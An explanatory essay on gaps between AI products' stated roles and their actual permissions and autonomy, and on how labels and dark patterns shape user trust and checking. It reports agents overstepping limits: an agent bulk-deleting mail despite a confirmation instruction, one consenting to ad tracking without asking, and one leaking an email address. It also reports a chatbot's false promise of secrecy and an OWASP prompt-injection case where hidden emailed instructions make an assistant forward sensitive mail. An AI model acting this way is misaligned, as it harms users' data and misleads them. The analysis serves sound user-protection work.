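# When an AI product's stated role differs from what it actually does

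## What a stated role is and the ways it can be wrong

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products usually give each one a role, such as assistant, copilot, autopilot, lawyer, therapist or employee. Buyers use that word to judge what the product is for, how much of a job to hand over and how closely to watch it. A product's *stated role* is what its maker says it is or does, whether in its name, advertising, on-screen text or manual. Its *actual function* is what it does in use, including what it could do with the access it has. The two can differ, and this matters most for an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions through software tools (such as sending a message or deleting a file) as well as producing text, because misunderstanding one may lead to an unwanted action and not just a bad answer.

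### The inbox assistant

The maker of an invented product, the inbox assistant, describes it as a tool that drafts replies to email. During setup, the user signs in to a mail account and accepts a permission request. From then on, the software can read the mailbox, write drafts, send messages from the user's address and move mail to the trash.

The maker has described the product in six places, and different people wrote the descriptions at different times.

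| Where | Wording | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Inbox Assistant" | It helps, and the user stays in charge |
| Advertisement | "Your replies, drafted" | It writes and the user sends |
| Persona line (the sentence that gives a chatbot its character) | "I'm your executive assistant" | It has the judgement of an experienced office worker |
| Settings screen | "Ask before sending: on" | It can send, after a check |
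| Documentation | "The assistant cannot send mail" | It cannot send at all |
| Tool description (text that explains a connected tool to the agent or its user) | "send_message: sends an email. trash_message: moves an email to the trash" | It can send and delete |

These six descriptions cannot all be true, even if nobody lied. Only the tool description, the most accurate of the six, mentions deletion. Few customers will ever open it, because it is mainly input for the model that runs the agent.

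Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives conflicting descriptions of the connector that links Claude to a Gmail account. In its product documentation for the connector, Anthropic states that Claude "can't create, send, or modify messages". Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors* lists sending, replying and forwarding among the things Claude can do. *Gmail*, the entry in Anthropic's connector directory, has a tagline about drafting replies, summarizing threads and searching, but its list of 24 tools includes ones for sending, forwarding and trashing mail. Someone who read only the product documentation would connect their account believing that the worst Claude could do was read something private.

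### What a role statement can misstate

A single role word implies several claims about a product, and some can be true while others are false. One of these claims is about competence, or how well the product does the work. Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98 percent accurate at telling machine-written text from human writing. The FTC (the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising) alleged that the model behind it could classify only academic writing effectively. The National Law Review reported that independent testing on general text found 53 percent accuracy, which is close to chance.

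Claiming professional status is different from claiming competence. A licence shows that a person has completed required training and answers to a regulator who can revoke it, but a chatbot can give sensible advice without either. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI over, among other things, a chatbot named "Emilie". Michigan Public (2026) reported that the chatbot's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient".

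*Permissions* are the actions that an agent's accounts, credentials and tools technically allow. A description can leave some of them out. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a security guide for software built on language models, gives the example of a tool for reading a database that logs in with an account that can also change and delete records.

*Autonomy* is how far an agent acts without a person approving each step. Summer Yue, who works on safety at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting on her email. It had worked as expected for weeks in a test inbox. Fortune (2026) reported that in her real inbox, the agent lost the instruction and deleted her mail in bulk while she ran to the computer to stop it. Yue knew the agent could delete mail, but she wrongly believed it would ask first.

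A role statement can also be wrong about who does the work. US prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with telling investors that AI completed purchases that contract workers were entering by hand. If contract workers wrote the inbox assistant's drafts, the drafts might be better than a machine's, but strangers would be reading the user's mail.

### Permission, autonomy and authority

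In ordinary speech, permission means what somebody has allowed. The technical sense is narrower and covers only what a system's credentials let it do. *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing robots, uses the ordinary sense when it separates permission from capability: being able to run a warehouse by itself does not alone authorize a robot to work by itself in a care home. For software agents, the technical sense needs its own name, because credentials often let an agent do more than anyone decided to allow. The inbox assistant, for example, can delete mail even though the user never decided that it should. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, draws a similar line when it recommends that permission systems distinguish the actions open to an agent from the user's own request.

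Autonomy varies independently of permission. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in a paper on the governance of agents, tie it to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025)'s central concern, the capacity to act without external direction or control. A finer scale appears in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do:

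- At A0 the system only observes.
- At A1 it analyzes and recommends but cannot itself cause a consequential effect.
- At A2 it acts after a person, or some equivalent outside check, approves.
- At A3 it acts by itself within set bounds.
- At A4 it can also delegate bounded authority to other agents.

The inbox assistant's advertisement describes an A1 product. The product is at A2 when "ask before sending" is on and working, and at A3 when the setting is off, with the same account access in both cases. Claude's Gmail connector works the same way. By default Claude asks before it sends, but in Auto mode it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action, and Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

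A level label is not much help without its definition. *ARC* defines A0 as a robot that a human drives by remote control, which is very different from a system that only watches.

An agent's *authority level* is its permissions and its autonomy in using them. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep computer services running, ranks systems by the strongest action each one takes without a new human decision, regardless of model size or fluency. A system that chooses its own diagnostic queries becomes more capable, but it gains no authority to change anything while its access is read-only. The survey's comparison of published systems records the authority they exercised in evaluations, not what their designs might permit. That is reasonable for comparing research, but the owner of a mailbox has to count unused access too, since an inbox assistant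 that has never sent a message on its own may still be able to.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on people who ask chatbots health questions, credits this distinction to the researchers Lee and See. A user who says in a survey that the inbox assistant is dependable is reporting trust, while one who sends its draft unread is showing reliance. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone with 300 unanswered messages may distrust the drafts and send them anyway. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and they argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. They define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice.

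*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches what the system can and will do in the conditions of use. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of what happens when lay users learn of a model's limitations, stresses that calibration is a relation between trust and capability, so researchers can learn little from a high or low trust score alone. A calibrated user of the inbox assistant might glance at a two-line acknowledgement before letting it go, read a reply to an angry client twice, and know that the software can send mail the user hasn't checked. Making users more suspicious across the board does not calibrate their trust, and *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* points out that it may just lead them to avoid the system.

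Most of this research concerns advice, which a person sees and then accepts or rejects, but people who rely on an agent often don't look at what it does at all. Yan (2026) comes closer to that situation in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, which reconstructs 30 episodes from public bug reports about three coding agents. For each episode, Yan asked what boundary the person had counted on when they let the agent continue without asking again. People had based that boundary on very unequal things, such as a rule in the software, a written instruction, a label on the screen or the agent's past behavior, and they treated the combination as a single boundary.

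Only some of those materials can restrict an agent. An *enforced limit* is a restriction that the surrounding software imposes whatever action the agent selects. A *stated limit* is only an instruction or a promise. "Ask before sending" could be either, and the settings screen looks the same in both cases. In 17 of Yan's 30 episodes, a control existed, but the person could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Only 3 episodes involved the failure of a hard control that the person had understood correctly. Yan picked well-documented cases, so these counts don't provide failure rates, but they suggest that an agent's limits can mislead people even when the software works as its developers built it.

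### Overstatement and understatement

A maker overstates a product's role when the product does less than described, or does it worse, and understates the role when the product can do more. A maker can do both with the same product. The inbox assistant's persona line overstates its judgement, while its advertisement understates its access.

When a company overstates what its product does, users rely on it too much and drop precautions they would otherwise have kept. A customer who took DoNotPay's advertised "robot lawyer" literally might not hire a human one. A teacher who believed a detector's claim of 98 percent accuracy might accuse a student on its result alone. Users sometimes discover the overstatement by using the product, since they can see when a draft is clumsy. The teacher can't discover it this way, because a wrong result from the detector looks the same as a right one.

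Understating a tool's role does harm earlier, when the user decides whether to grant access. People weigh the risks of the functions they know about. With a drafting tool, the worst they imagine is a bad draft, which they expect to catch before sending. They don't consider that the tool might also send or delete emails, so they have no reason to check the sent folder, connect a less sensitive account or keep backups. An unknown risk like this is worse than a large one they know about, because they can at least prepare for the known risk.

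OWASP describes such a case. A developer builds an assistant that summarizes incoming mail, but the plug-in it uses can also send messages. An attacker emails the user hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding what it finds. OWASP lists three ways to prevent this: using a plug-in that can only read mail, logging in with read-only access, or requiring the user to press send on every message. Any one of them would work, which illustrates why permissions and autonomy need separate descriptions.

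Yan gives a small real example under the label "unseen capability". A coding agent received the email address its user had signed in with, and the address ended up in the records attached to the user's code. The user had not known the agent could do this. Across all 30 episodes, no report described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 the person noticed only after damage had occurred. Ordinary use does little to reveal that a stated role is understated, because users can't see a capability in action until the agent uses it.

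Makers do not always choose to understate what a product can do. An outside program gets access to Gmail through *scopes*, named bundles of permitted actions that the user approves at sign-in. Google describes the drafting scope as "Manage drafts and send emails", and no scope covers drafting alone. A developer who wanted an inbox assistant that could only draft would still have to request permission to send, and then block sending in the product's own software. Deletion is more of a choice, because the drafting scope does not mention it and only Google's broadest scope allows permanent deletion that skips the trash.

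### Deception, careless wording and drift

A description may be wrong because the maker meant to mislead, because nobody chose the words carefully, or because the product changed and the description wasn't updated. All three affect the user in much the same way, but the remedies differ. Penalties can deter a company from lying, but they do less about a vague word that a whole industry uses loosely.

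*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that "agent" has no standard definition and that leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI's definition is about accomplishing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's is about models directing their own processes and use of tools. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) collected 102 products marketed as AI agents and caution that some may have none of the properties researchers expect of an agent. They also watched 31 newcomers use two real agents, Operator and Manus. When Operator needed a login to make slides, it prompted users to "Take Over", and some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. One complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Better wording could fix that, and so could testing the wording on people who have never seen the product.

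Drift needs a different fix, and Claude's Gmail connector shows how it happens. Anthropic's early help page, *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, said that the integrations did not support creating or modifying email. Later, Claude could draft emails but not send them, according to the blog of Fyxer, an email-software company. Anthropic added sending in August 2026 (Android Authority, 2026). Ben Schoon's article *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* said that Claude needed approval before sending by default, but users could change this.

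Each description was presumably accurate when written. The documentation that calls the connector read-only seems to date from the earliest version. But it mentions the Ultra subscription tier, which the early help page does not, so somebody probably edited it later without correcting the part about sending. A company can prevent this by treating its descriptions as part of each release, so that it cannot ship the ability to send mail until someone has updated every page that says the agent can't. Punishing dishonesty or defining "agent" better would not help here. The company also needs to tell people who connected their accounts under the old description about the change, and ideally get their agreement, before the agent can use the new ability.

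## How names and role labels change what people expect and check

Someone who has just installed the inbox assistant knows its name and perhaps its advertisement, but not how it behaves. The label might lead them to expect that it writes decent drafts and never sends anything. That expectation affects how closely they read the drafts and whether they ever open the sent folder. If they read the drafts, they soon learn how good they are, but if they never open the sent folder, they will keep assuming that the assistant sends nothing, whether or not that is true.

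Lee and See described a loop of this kind in *Trust in Automation* (2004), in which trust guides how people rely on a system, and what they observe while relying on it changes their trust. Besides calibration, they considered the resolution and specificity of trust. *Resolution* is how closely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, people trust a tool that is right 60 percent of the time about as much as one that is right 90 percent. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to one function or to the whole system. Role words probably make trust less specific, since "assistant" covers drafting, sorting and sending, and someone who has had good drafts may also trust the product to sort and send.

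The evidence comes from separate studies, each covering part of this loop.

### What drivers expected from five names

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Interviewers gave each driver two of five system names at random: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. They asked which behaviors would be safe while each system was on, without naming the car brands or explaining what the systems did. About 800 drivers answered for each name.

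Forty-eight percent of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or lower for the four other system names, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019). Six percent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3 percent for the other names. Teoh (2020) reports in *What's in a name?* that Autopilot had the highest figure for every behavior in the survey, while the other four names differed less from one another.

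All five systems needed an attentive driver, so the technology does not explain the gap. Super Cruise was the only one that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it used a camera to check whether they were looking at the road. If people had been answering from knowledge of the designs, Super Cruise should have had the highest hands-off figure.

Some drivers probably recognized Autopilot as Tesla's even though the survey left out the brand, and answered from what they had heard about the company. The survey also recorded what people said would be safe, and they may behave differently in a moving car. But few of them had ever driven with such a system, so their answers mostly reflect expectations before use. Tesla's manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and whether small print can correct the impression a name gives later became a legal question in California.

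### What happened to expectations after use

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) told participants that a travel chatbot was modeled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A control group got no description. Everyone then did a short task, using the chatbot to plan a trip from Montreal.

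There was no chatbot. Five hired customer-support workers typed the replies, using a database of flights and hotels, and they did not know which description each participant had read. The quality of the service therefore had nothing to do with the label. The first study, with 140 participants, produced these averages on five-point scales:

| Rating | Low-competence label (toddler, teenager) | High-competence label (executive, professional) |
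|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the task | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the task | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

Khadpe and colleagues think the order reversed because people judged the service by the gap between what they had expected and what they got, so they were pleasantly surprised when a system described as a toddler could book a hotel. In another of their studies, though, people who had not yet tried the system were more drawn to descriptions that made it sound competent. That gives sellers a reason to overstate a product's role, because an impressive name attracts customers before they have a chance to be disappointed.

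This 2020 experiment used humans in place of software, and today's users have years of experience with real chatbots. It also measured people's opinions, not whether they checked anything. But the control group's expectations averaged 2.99, almost as high as those of people who had read the competent-sounding labels, and that result probably still applies. Since leaving out the grand title had little effect, a maker who wants modest expectations may have to lower them deliberately.

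### The AI employee experiment

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured checking directly. Wiles works at Boston University and her co-authors work at the research institute of the consulting firm BCG. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23 percent of whom said their organization already listed AI agents on an organization or workflow chart.

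About a week later, the researchers invited the managers to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Finance managers got budgets and human resources managers got job descriptions, with 20 minutes to review as many as they could. All three groups saw the same drafts. One group read that the managers themselves had produced the drafts with an AI tool, another that the author was "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them, and the third that the author was Alex, a human employee. The final analysis covers 813 managers, of whom 713 submitted a usable review.

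Across all managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. The effects appeared among managers whose organizations had already put AI on an org chart. In the table, the figures in the "AI employee" columns are the average for the "AI tool" group plus the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label.

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: AI employee | AI on the chart: AI tool | AI on the chart: AI employee |
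|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught per 100 | 41 | 41 | 37 | 30 |
| Share of flagged items that were real errors | 70% | 68% | 70% | 62% |
| Asked for a further review when asking could cost them | 46% | 48% | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 59% | 58% | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 14% | 17% | 19% | 27% |

In organizations that list AI on the org chart, managers caught about seven fewer errors in every hundred when they thought an AI employee, rather than a tool, had written the draft. The draft paper reports a 16 percent decline, but that is the drop in the F1 score (from 0.44 to 0.37), which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were correct. The number of errors caught fell by about 19 percent. The label is a smaller problem than managers' low detection rate overall, because even those who thought they were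 checking a tool's work missed well over half the errors.

#### How far to believe it

The three groups read introductions that differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, while those in the ALEX-3 group read that it had been on the team for six months and appeared on the department's chart. People might reasonably check a six-month colleague less than a new tool, but time on the team is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the human Alex was described as having the same six months and the same place on the chart. In the organizations with AI on a chart, managers who thought Alex had written the drafts showed no comparable decline in errors caught. They caught an estimated five or so more errors per 100 than managers in the tool group.

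The subgroup is small. Wiles and colleagues don't give its size, but if it still made up 23 percent of the final sample of 813, there were about 60 managers per label. The difference between the two kinds of organization was significant at the 5 percent level for errors caught, at the 1 percent level for requests for review, and only at the 10 percent level for the shift of responsibility.

The study did not randomly assign managers to organizations. Organizations that put AI on their org chart were larger and used AI more. The researchers checked whether daily AI use, firm size or working in technology produced the same pattern, and none did. Seniority remains a possible explanation, because 43 percent of respondents in organizations with AI on the chart were in the lowest of three management grades, compared with 30 percent elsewhere.

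It is also unclear whether the researchers planned the split in advance. The public part of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the outcomes but does not mention organization charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. The trial is decent evidence for a pattern worth trying to replicate, but weak evidence about the exact size of the effect.

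#### Why managers might check less

The results do not fit very well with the explanation that "employee" made the AI sound more capable. Managers' confidence in signing off the documents did not change significantly, and in the organizations with AI on the org chart they asked for more outside review, which they would be unlikely to do if they trusted the work more.

Wiles and colleagues suggest that the label changes whose job it is to check the work. Someone who writes a budget with a tool expects to answer for it as its author, while a supervisor who approves an employee's budget shares responsibility for mistakes with the employee. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's errors, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compared this to naming a spreadsheet Steve and then concluding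 that Steve made the mistake. But an organization can't discipline or retrain ALEX-3 in any meaningful way, as it could a human employee. Kropp, a co-author, told Fortune (2026) that an AI cannot be accountable, so some person has to be responsible for the process.

If this is right, a role label can reduce checking by changing who people expect to catch mistakes, even if it doesn't change their beliefs about accuracy.

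Asking for another review may have been sensible. Managers gained tickets if they asked after catching fewer than half the errors and lost tickets if they asked after catching more. In the organizations with AI on an org chart, managers checked badly under the employee label but seemed to recognize this, since the label made their choice of whether to ask roughly 17 percentage points more likely to match how well they had done.

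Whether the employee label would make the finished documents worse depends on the next reviewer, and the experiment didn't include one. If a second reviewer found 37 percent of the errors the manager missed, about 49 errors in 100 would be caught under either label. Under the tool label, the manager catches 37, and a second review happens half the time and adds about 12 on average. Under the employee label, the manager catches 30, and a second review happens 72 percent of the time and adds about 19. The organization would therefore need 44 percent more second reviews under the employee label to get the same quality. But if the second reviewer also saw the draft as an AI employee's work and found only 30 percent of the remaining errors, the total under that label would drop to about 45.

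#### The 18 percent in press accounts

Many readers will have seen this experiment reported as a claim that managers catch 18 percent fewer errors. The figure appears in BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarizes a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the team, and in BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* piece. Both attribute it to a study of more than 1,200 managers, but that is the size of the survey, not the experiment. Neither mentions that the effect was confined to a subgroup.

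The March 2026 draft is marked preliminary, and later versions exist. HCAMag describes one from July that still gives about 16 percent. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post that borrows the paper's title, reports 17 percent from a more recent version. Heil also notes that the average effect was still small and not significant, and that the split by organization chart was not the main one the researchers had registered. The difference between 16 and 18 percent hardly matters, but leaving out the subgroup turns a finding about organizations that have made the "AI employee" official into a finding about everybody. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports both the null average and the subgroup.

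Labels involving AI sometimes make people less trusting. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They had a 68 percent chance of trusting an employee who had not used AI and a 24 percent chance of trusting one who had. In these experiments, the label meant that a person had handed over part of their own job, which is very different from introducing the AI as a colleague with a job of its own.

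### What experience corrects

A wrong expectation would do limited harm if people corrected it after a few days of use. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether experience corrects expectations, under conditions that made learning easy. Their 240 participants worked with one simulated AI on three tasks of ten questions each. The researchers set its accuracy at 30 percent for grammar, 60 percent for travel planning and 90 percent for questions about pictures. For every question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI do it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

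The researchers compared those estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an earlier belief with new evidence. If a person's starting estimate is *b*, and they hold it as firmly as if they had already seen *n* answers, then after *t* more answers, of which *k* were right, the estimate should be

(*nb* + *k*) / (*n* + *t*).

Suppose a confident product name leads a user to expect the AI to be right 80 percent of the time, and the user gives that belief as much weight as ten past answers. The AI then gets three of the next ten right. The Bayesian formula puts the user's new estimate at (8 + 3) / 20, or 55 percent. That is still far above the 30 percent the user just saw, because the starting belief counts as much as the new evidence. Biswas and colleagues found that participants revised their beliefs at roughly half the Bayesian rate, which would leave this user at about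 68 percent.

People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next 3 to 4 points higher, although accuracy on grammar had no bearing on accuracy with pictures. This is the low specificity that Lee and See described. The experiment did not vary the AI's label, but the result suggests that expectations set by a general role word such as "assistant" would be hard to correct through use, since good experience in one part of the job raises expectations for the others.

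Participants in that experiment saw the right answer every time. By contrast, in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK judged an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions without learning which were correct, and their trust did not become better calibrated as they went along. One group learned during the introduction that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion. That group's trust in individual predictions was better calibrated, while extra examples of confident or unconfident predictions did not reliably help the other groups.

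The missing answers are a plausible explanation for the difference in learning, but this is only a guess because the two experiments differ in many ways. Many real products resemble the skin lesion task in that users don't see the correct answers. For example, a teacher using an AI-text detector is never told which essays AI actually wrote.

Even when a system shows its state, people may not be able to understand it. In a second study, IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos of the dashboard in a Mercedes with adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Most struggled to understand what was happening when the car had not detected a vehicle ahead because that vehicle was still out of range. A short training session did not fix this problem. It helped people notice that lane centering had switched off, but they often couldn't say why.

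The closest test for agents is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), in which 248 people used an agent for simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers varied whether users took part in the planning, the execution or both. Taking part could help users repair bad plans and fix mistakes during execution, but it did not calibrate their trust in the outcome. The researchers think people trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans looked plausible. Taking part also demanded more mental effort and lowered users' confidence in their decisions. So asking users to approve every step of an agent's work may improve the work without teaching them when the agent can be left alone.

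What people learn about an AI also depends on which tasks they try. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) is a theoretical paper about AI whose ability varies sharply between similar-looking tasks. In its model, workers who stick to tasks they know to be safe stop collecting evidence about the others, so they can miss an improvement in the AI. A modest label could have the same effect if someone who thinks the inbox assistant only drafts emails never asks it to sort them.

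### Why use teaches little about permissions

All of these studies concern how well a system performs. Permissions are harder to learn about by using the system, because a permission has no visible effect until the agent uses it.

Suppose someone has used the inbox assistant for three months and it has never deleted a message. That record is certain if the software cannot delete mail, and nearly certain if it can but has had no occasion to. By Bayes' rule, the record should hardly change the user's mind, so their belief about deletion is still roughly the one the advertisement gave them. Over the same period, they may have read 500 drafts and learned something about quality from each.

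In practice the quiet months are likely to feel like reassurance, as the weeks with a test inbox may have done for Summer Yue.

Autonomy falls somewhere in between. Each time the inbox assistant asks before sending, the user gets a little evidence that it asks, but only under conditions like those so far. Even after a hundred requests for approval, the user can't tell whether the approval requirement is enforced or only stated.

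On the other hand, permissions are much easier to look up than accuracy, which has to be estimated from a sample and varies with the kind of task. An agent's credentials determine whether it can delete mail, so the maker can check them and tell the user, who would otherwise find out by losing mail. The skin lesion experiment is somewhat encouraging because disclosure helped where experience had not, although the disclosure concerned a weakness in performance rather than a permission.

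### Whether calibration is the right goal

Some researchers doubt that trust calibration can be measured well enough to build on. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* provides some evidence for this doubt. Its participants could barely distinguish between how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy they thought it was and how accurate they guessed it to be. The 15 cases each person saw explained much more of the variation in their answers than anything the researchers told them beforehand. Researchers also have to decide whether trust should match the system's overall accuracy or the accuracy a participant observed. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time in general but was right in only 60 percent of the cases one participant saw, a participant who reports 60 percent is well calibrated to their own experience but badly calibrated to the system.

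Another complaint is that even perfect calibration may not produce good decisions. He and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Zhang and co-authors in which calibrating trust was not enough to improve decisions made with AI advice. A user may know that an AI is wrong a fifth of the time without knowing which answers are wrong. Incentives can also lead to poor decisions. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models an unbiased worker who weighs the effort of checking against the personal consequences of a mistake. Because the employer faces different consequences, such a worker can rationally delegate too much and check too little. In the model, arbitrarily small differences in how well people can verify AI output can lead to very different behavior.

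These are good reasons to distrust studies that measure only a trust score. They apply less to studies that count what people do, such as how many errors they catch, or that ask what people believe about permissions. A researcher can ask users whether the inbox assistant can send or delete mail, then check their answers against the assistant's credentials. Each answer is right or wrong, so the researcher doesn't need to choose a scale or benchmark. But users who answer correctly may still not take precautions.

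Better names will not fix the incentive problem. If managers check less because they no longer feel responsible for mistakes, the organization has to hold them responsible again. Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every AI agent a named person who answers for its work, and setting minimum standards of review for important decisions so that people cannot pass a document along without reading it.

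## Interface and conversation tactics that hide what a system does

A product's setup screens and its answers about itself can keep users from correcting a wrong idea they got from its name. For example, the maker of the inbox assistant could put the permission to send mail on a screen that most people click through, and a user who asks the assistant about its access might be told "I only help with drafts".

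Researchers use the term *dark patterns* for designs that steer or deceive users against their own interests. Harry Brignull introduced the term in 2010 and collected examples from websites in a "Hall of Shame". *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021), a review of the research, also includes work that Conti and Sobiesk published in 2010, before the term was widely used. Later researchers sorted the examples into families such as *obstruction*, which makes it harder to choose what the company doesn't want, and *sneaking*, which slips in something the user would object to. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found at least one dark pattern in 95 percent of popular mobile apps.

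Researchers disagree about whether a dark pattern has to be deliberate. The legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users", manipulate them or make it hard for them to express their real preferences. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a Center for Democracy & Technology report, also counts designs that mislead people by accident. The wider definition suits chatbots because often no person wrote the misleading sentence, but it makes "dark pattern" a weaker accusation.

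### Tactics that hide a product's role

Joshi and colleagues list 37 patterns that could appear in chatbots. Many concern how much money or time users spend on the app, and only some affect what users believe a product is for.

One such tactic is to bundle permissions, so that a single approval covers more than the task needs. Google's permission scope for drafting email also covers sending it, so developers who need only drafting must request both. A maker can also bundle permissions by making an optional one look compulsory. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), an agent running on GPT-4o had to subscribe to a content creator on a page that also asked for consent to personalized advertising. The wording made the consent look necessary, so the agent gave it without asking its user.

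Makers can also turn access on by default. ChatGPT saves conversations unless the user deletes them or chooses a temporary chat, and Joshi and colleagues note that chatbot conversations are commonly used for training unless the user finds the setting and turns it off. A maker that shipped an inbox assistant with "send routine replies automatically" already on would be using the same tactic with more at stake.

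People often miss these subtle designs. In *SusBench*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2026) altered pages on 55 real websites for shopping, travel and similar services while 29 people used them. Participants avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided more obvious tactics, such as guilt-inducing language and fake reviews, more than 85 percent of the time.

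A chatbot's conversation can hide the product's limits, just as small print can. When Joshi and colleagues told Meta AI they had a secret to share and asked it to promise not to tell, it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". Company staff and contractors may read such chats, but the chat window rarely indicates this.

An assistant may also favor products from its maker or a sponsor. The word "assistant" suggests something that works for the user, but an inbox assistant that answered every scheduling request by recommending its maker's calendar would be working partly for its maker. Disclosing the sponsorship may not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them toward sponsored products. Labels reading "Sponsored" did not significantly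 reduce the effect.

#### Expertise fog

A claim of expertise can hide a product's limits even when every setting is visible. In *Expertise Fog on the GPT Store*, Wolfe and Hiniker studied OpenAI's marketplace for custom versions of ChatGPT, known as GPTs. They define *expertise fog* as manipulatively directing people to a source the interface presents as an expert, without adequately establishing that it can offer expertise.

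In February 2024 they searched the store for legal, medical and financial GPTs and recorded the top ten results for each. The first legal result, Legal+, was described as "your personal AI lawyer" and had already been used in more than 10,000 conversations. Another was described as a "friendly virtual doctor". Unless its builder had added documents or connected an outside service, a GPT like these was the ordinary GPT-4 model with extra instructions. Those instructions could be just a few lines long, and by default another GPT drafted them for the builder.

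It is hard for users to tell whether a product has the legal expertise it claims. They can recognize a hidden cancel button once they find it, but judging legal advice takes a lawyer, and they were trying to manage without one. Wolfe and Hiniker say that they could not assess the advice either, so their paper shows that the store gave people no good reason to believe the claims of expertise, but not how bad the advice was.

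They recommend testing expert GPTs in their own field, labeling them as tools, showing their shortcomings prominently and disclosing what each one is made of. Disclosure is probably the easiest of these. A layperson would learn a good deal from a line reading "GPT-4 with written instructions and no legal database", without having to judge the advice.

### How strongly a design can change a choice

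In an experiment published in 2021, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns on a representative sample of American consumers. Participants took an online privacy survey in which most of the questions were decoys, as Deceptive Design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined* explains. Near the end, they read that the researchers had automatically enrolled them in an identity theft protection plan. Versions of the survey differed in what people had to do to decline the plan. Participants believed their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, but the researchers never charged anyone and told everyone the truth afterwards.

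Strahilevitz (2022) gives these acceptance rates:

| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit the survey as declining |
|---|---|---|
| No dark patterns | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

If the design deterred nobody who wanted the plan, the mild version changed the outcome for about 17 percent of the people who would otherwise have declined, and the aggressive version did so for 29 to 35 percent, depending on how one counts the people who quit.

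Shi and colleagues report that the aggressive version got more sign-ups but also made people angry and distrustful, while the mild version often went unnoticed. A company that wants to keep its customers may therefore prefer the mild version. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version.

Unlike buying a plan, granting an app access to a mailbox costs nothing at the time, so people may have even less reason to resist, but the experiment didn't test this.

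### When the tactic is part of a conversation

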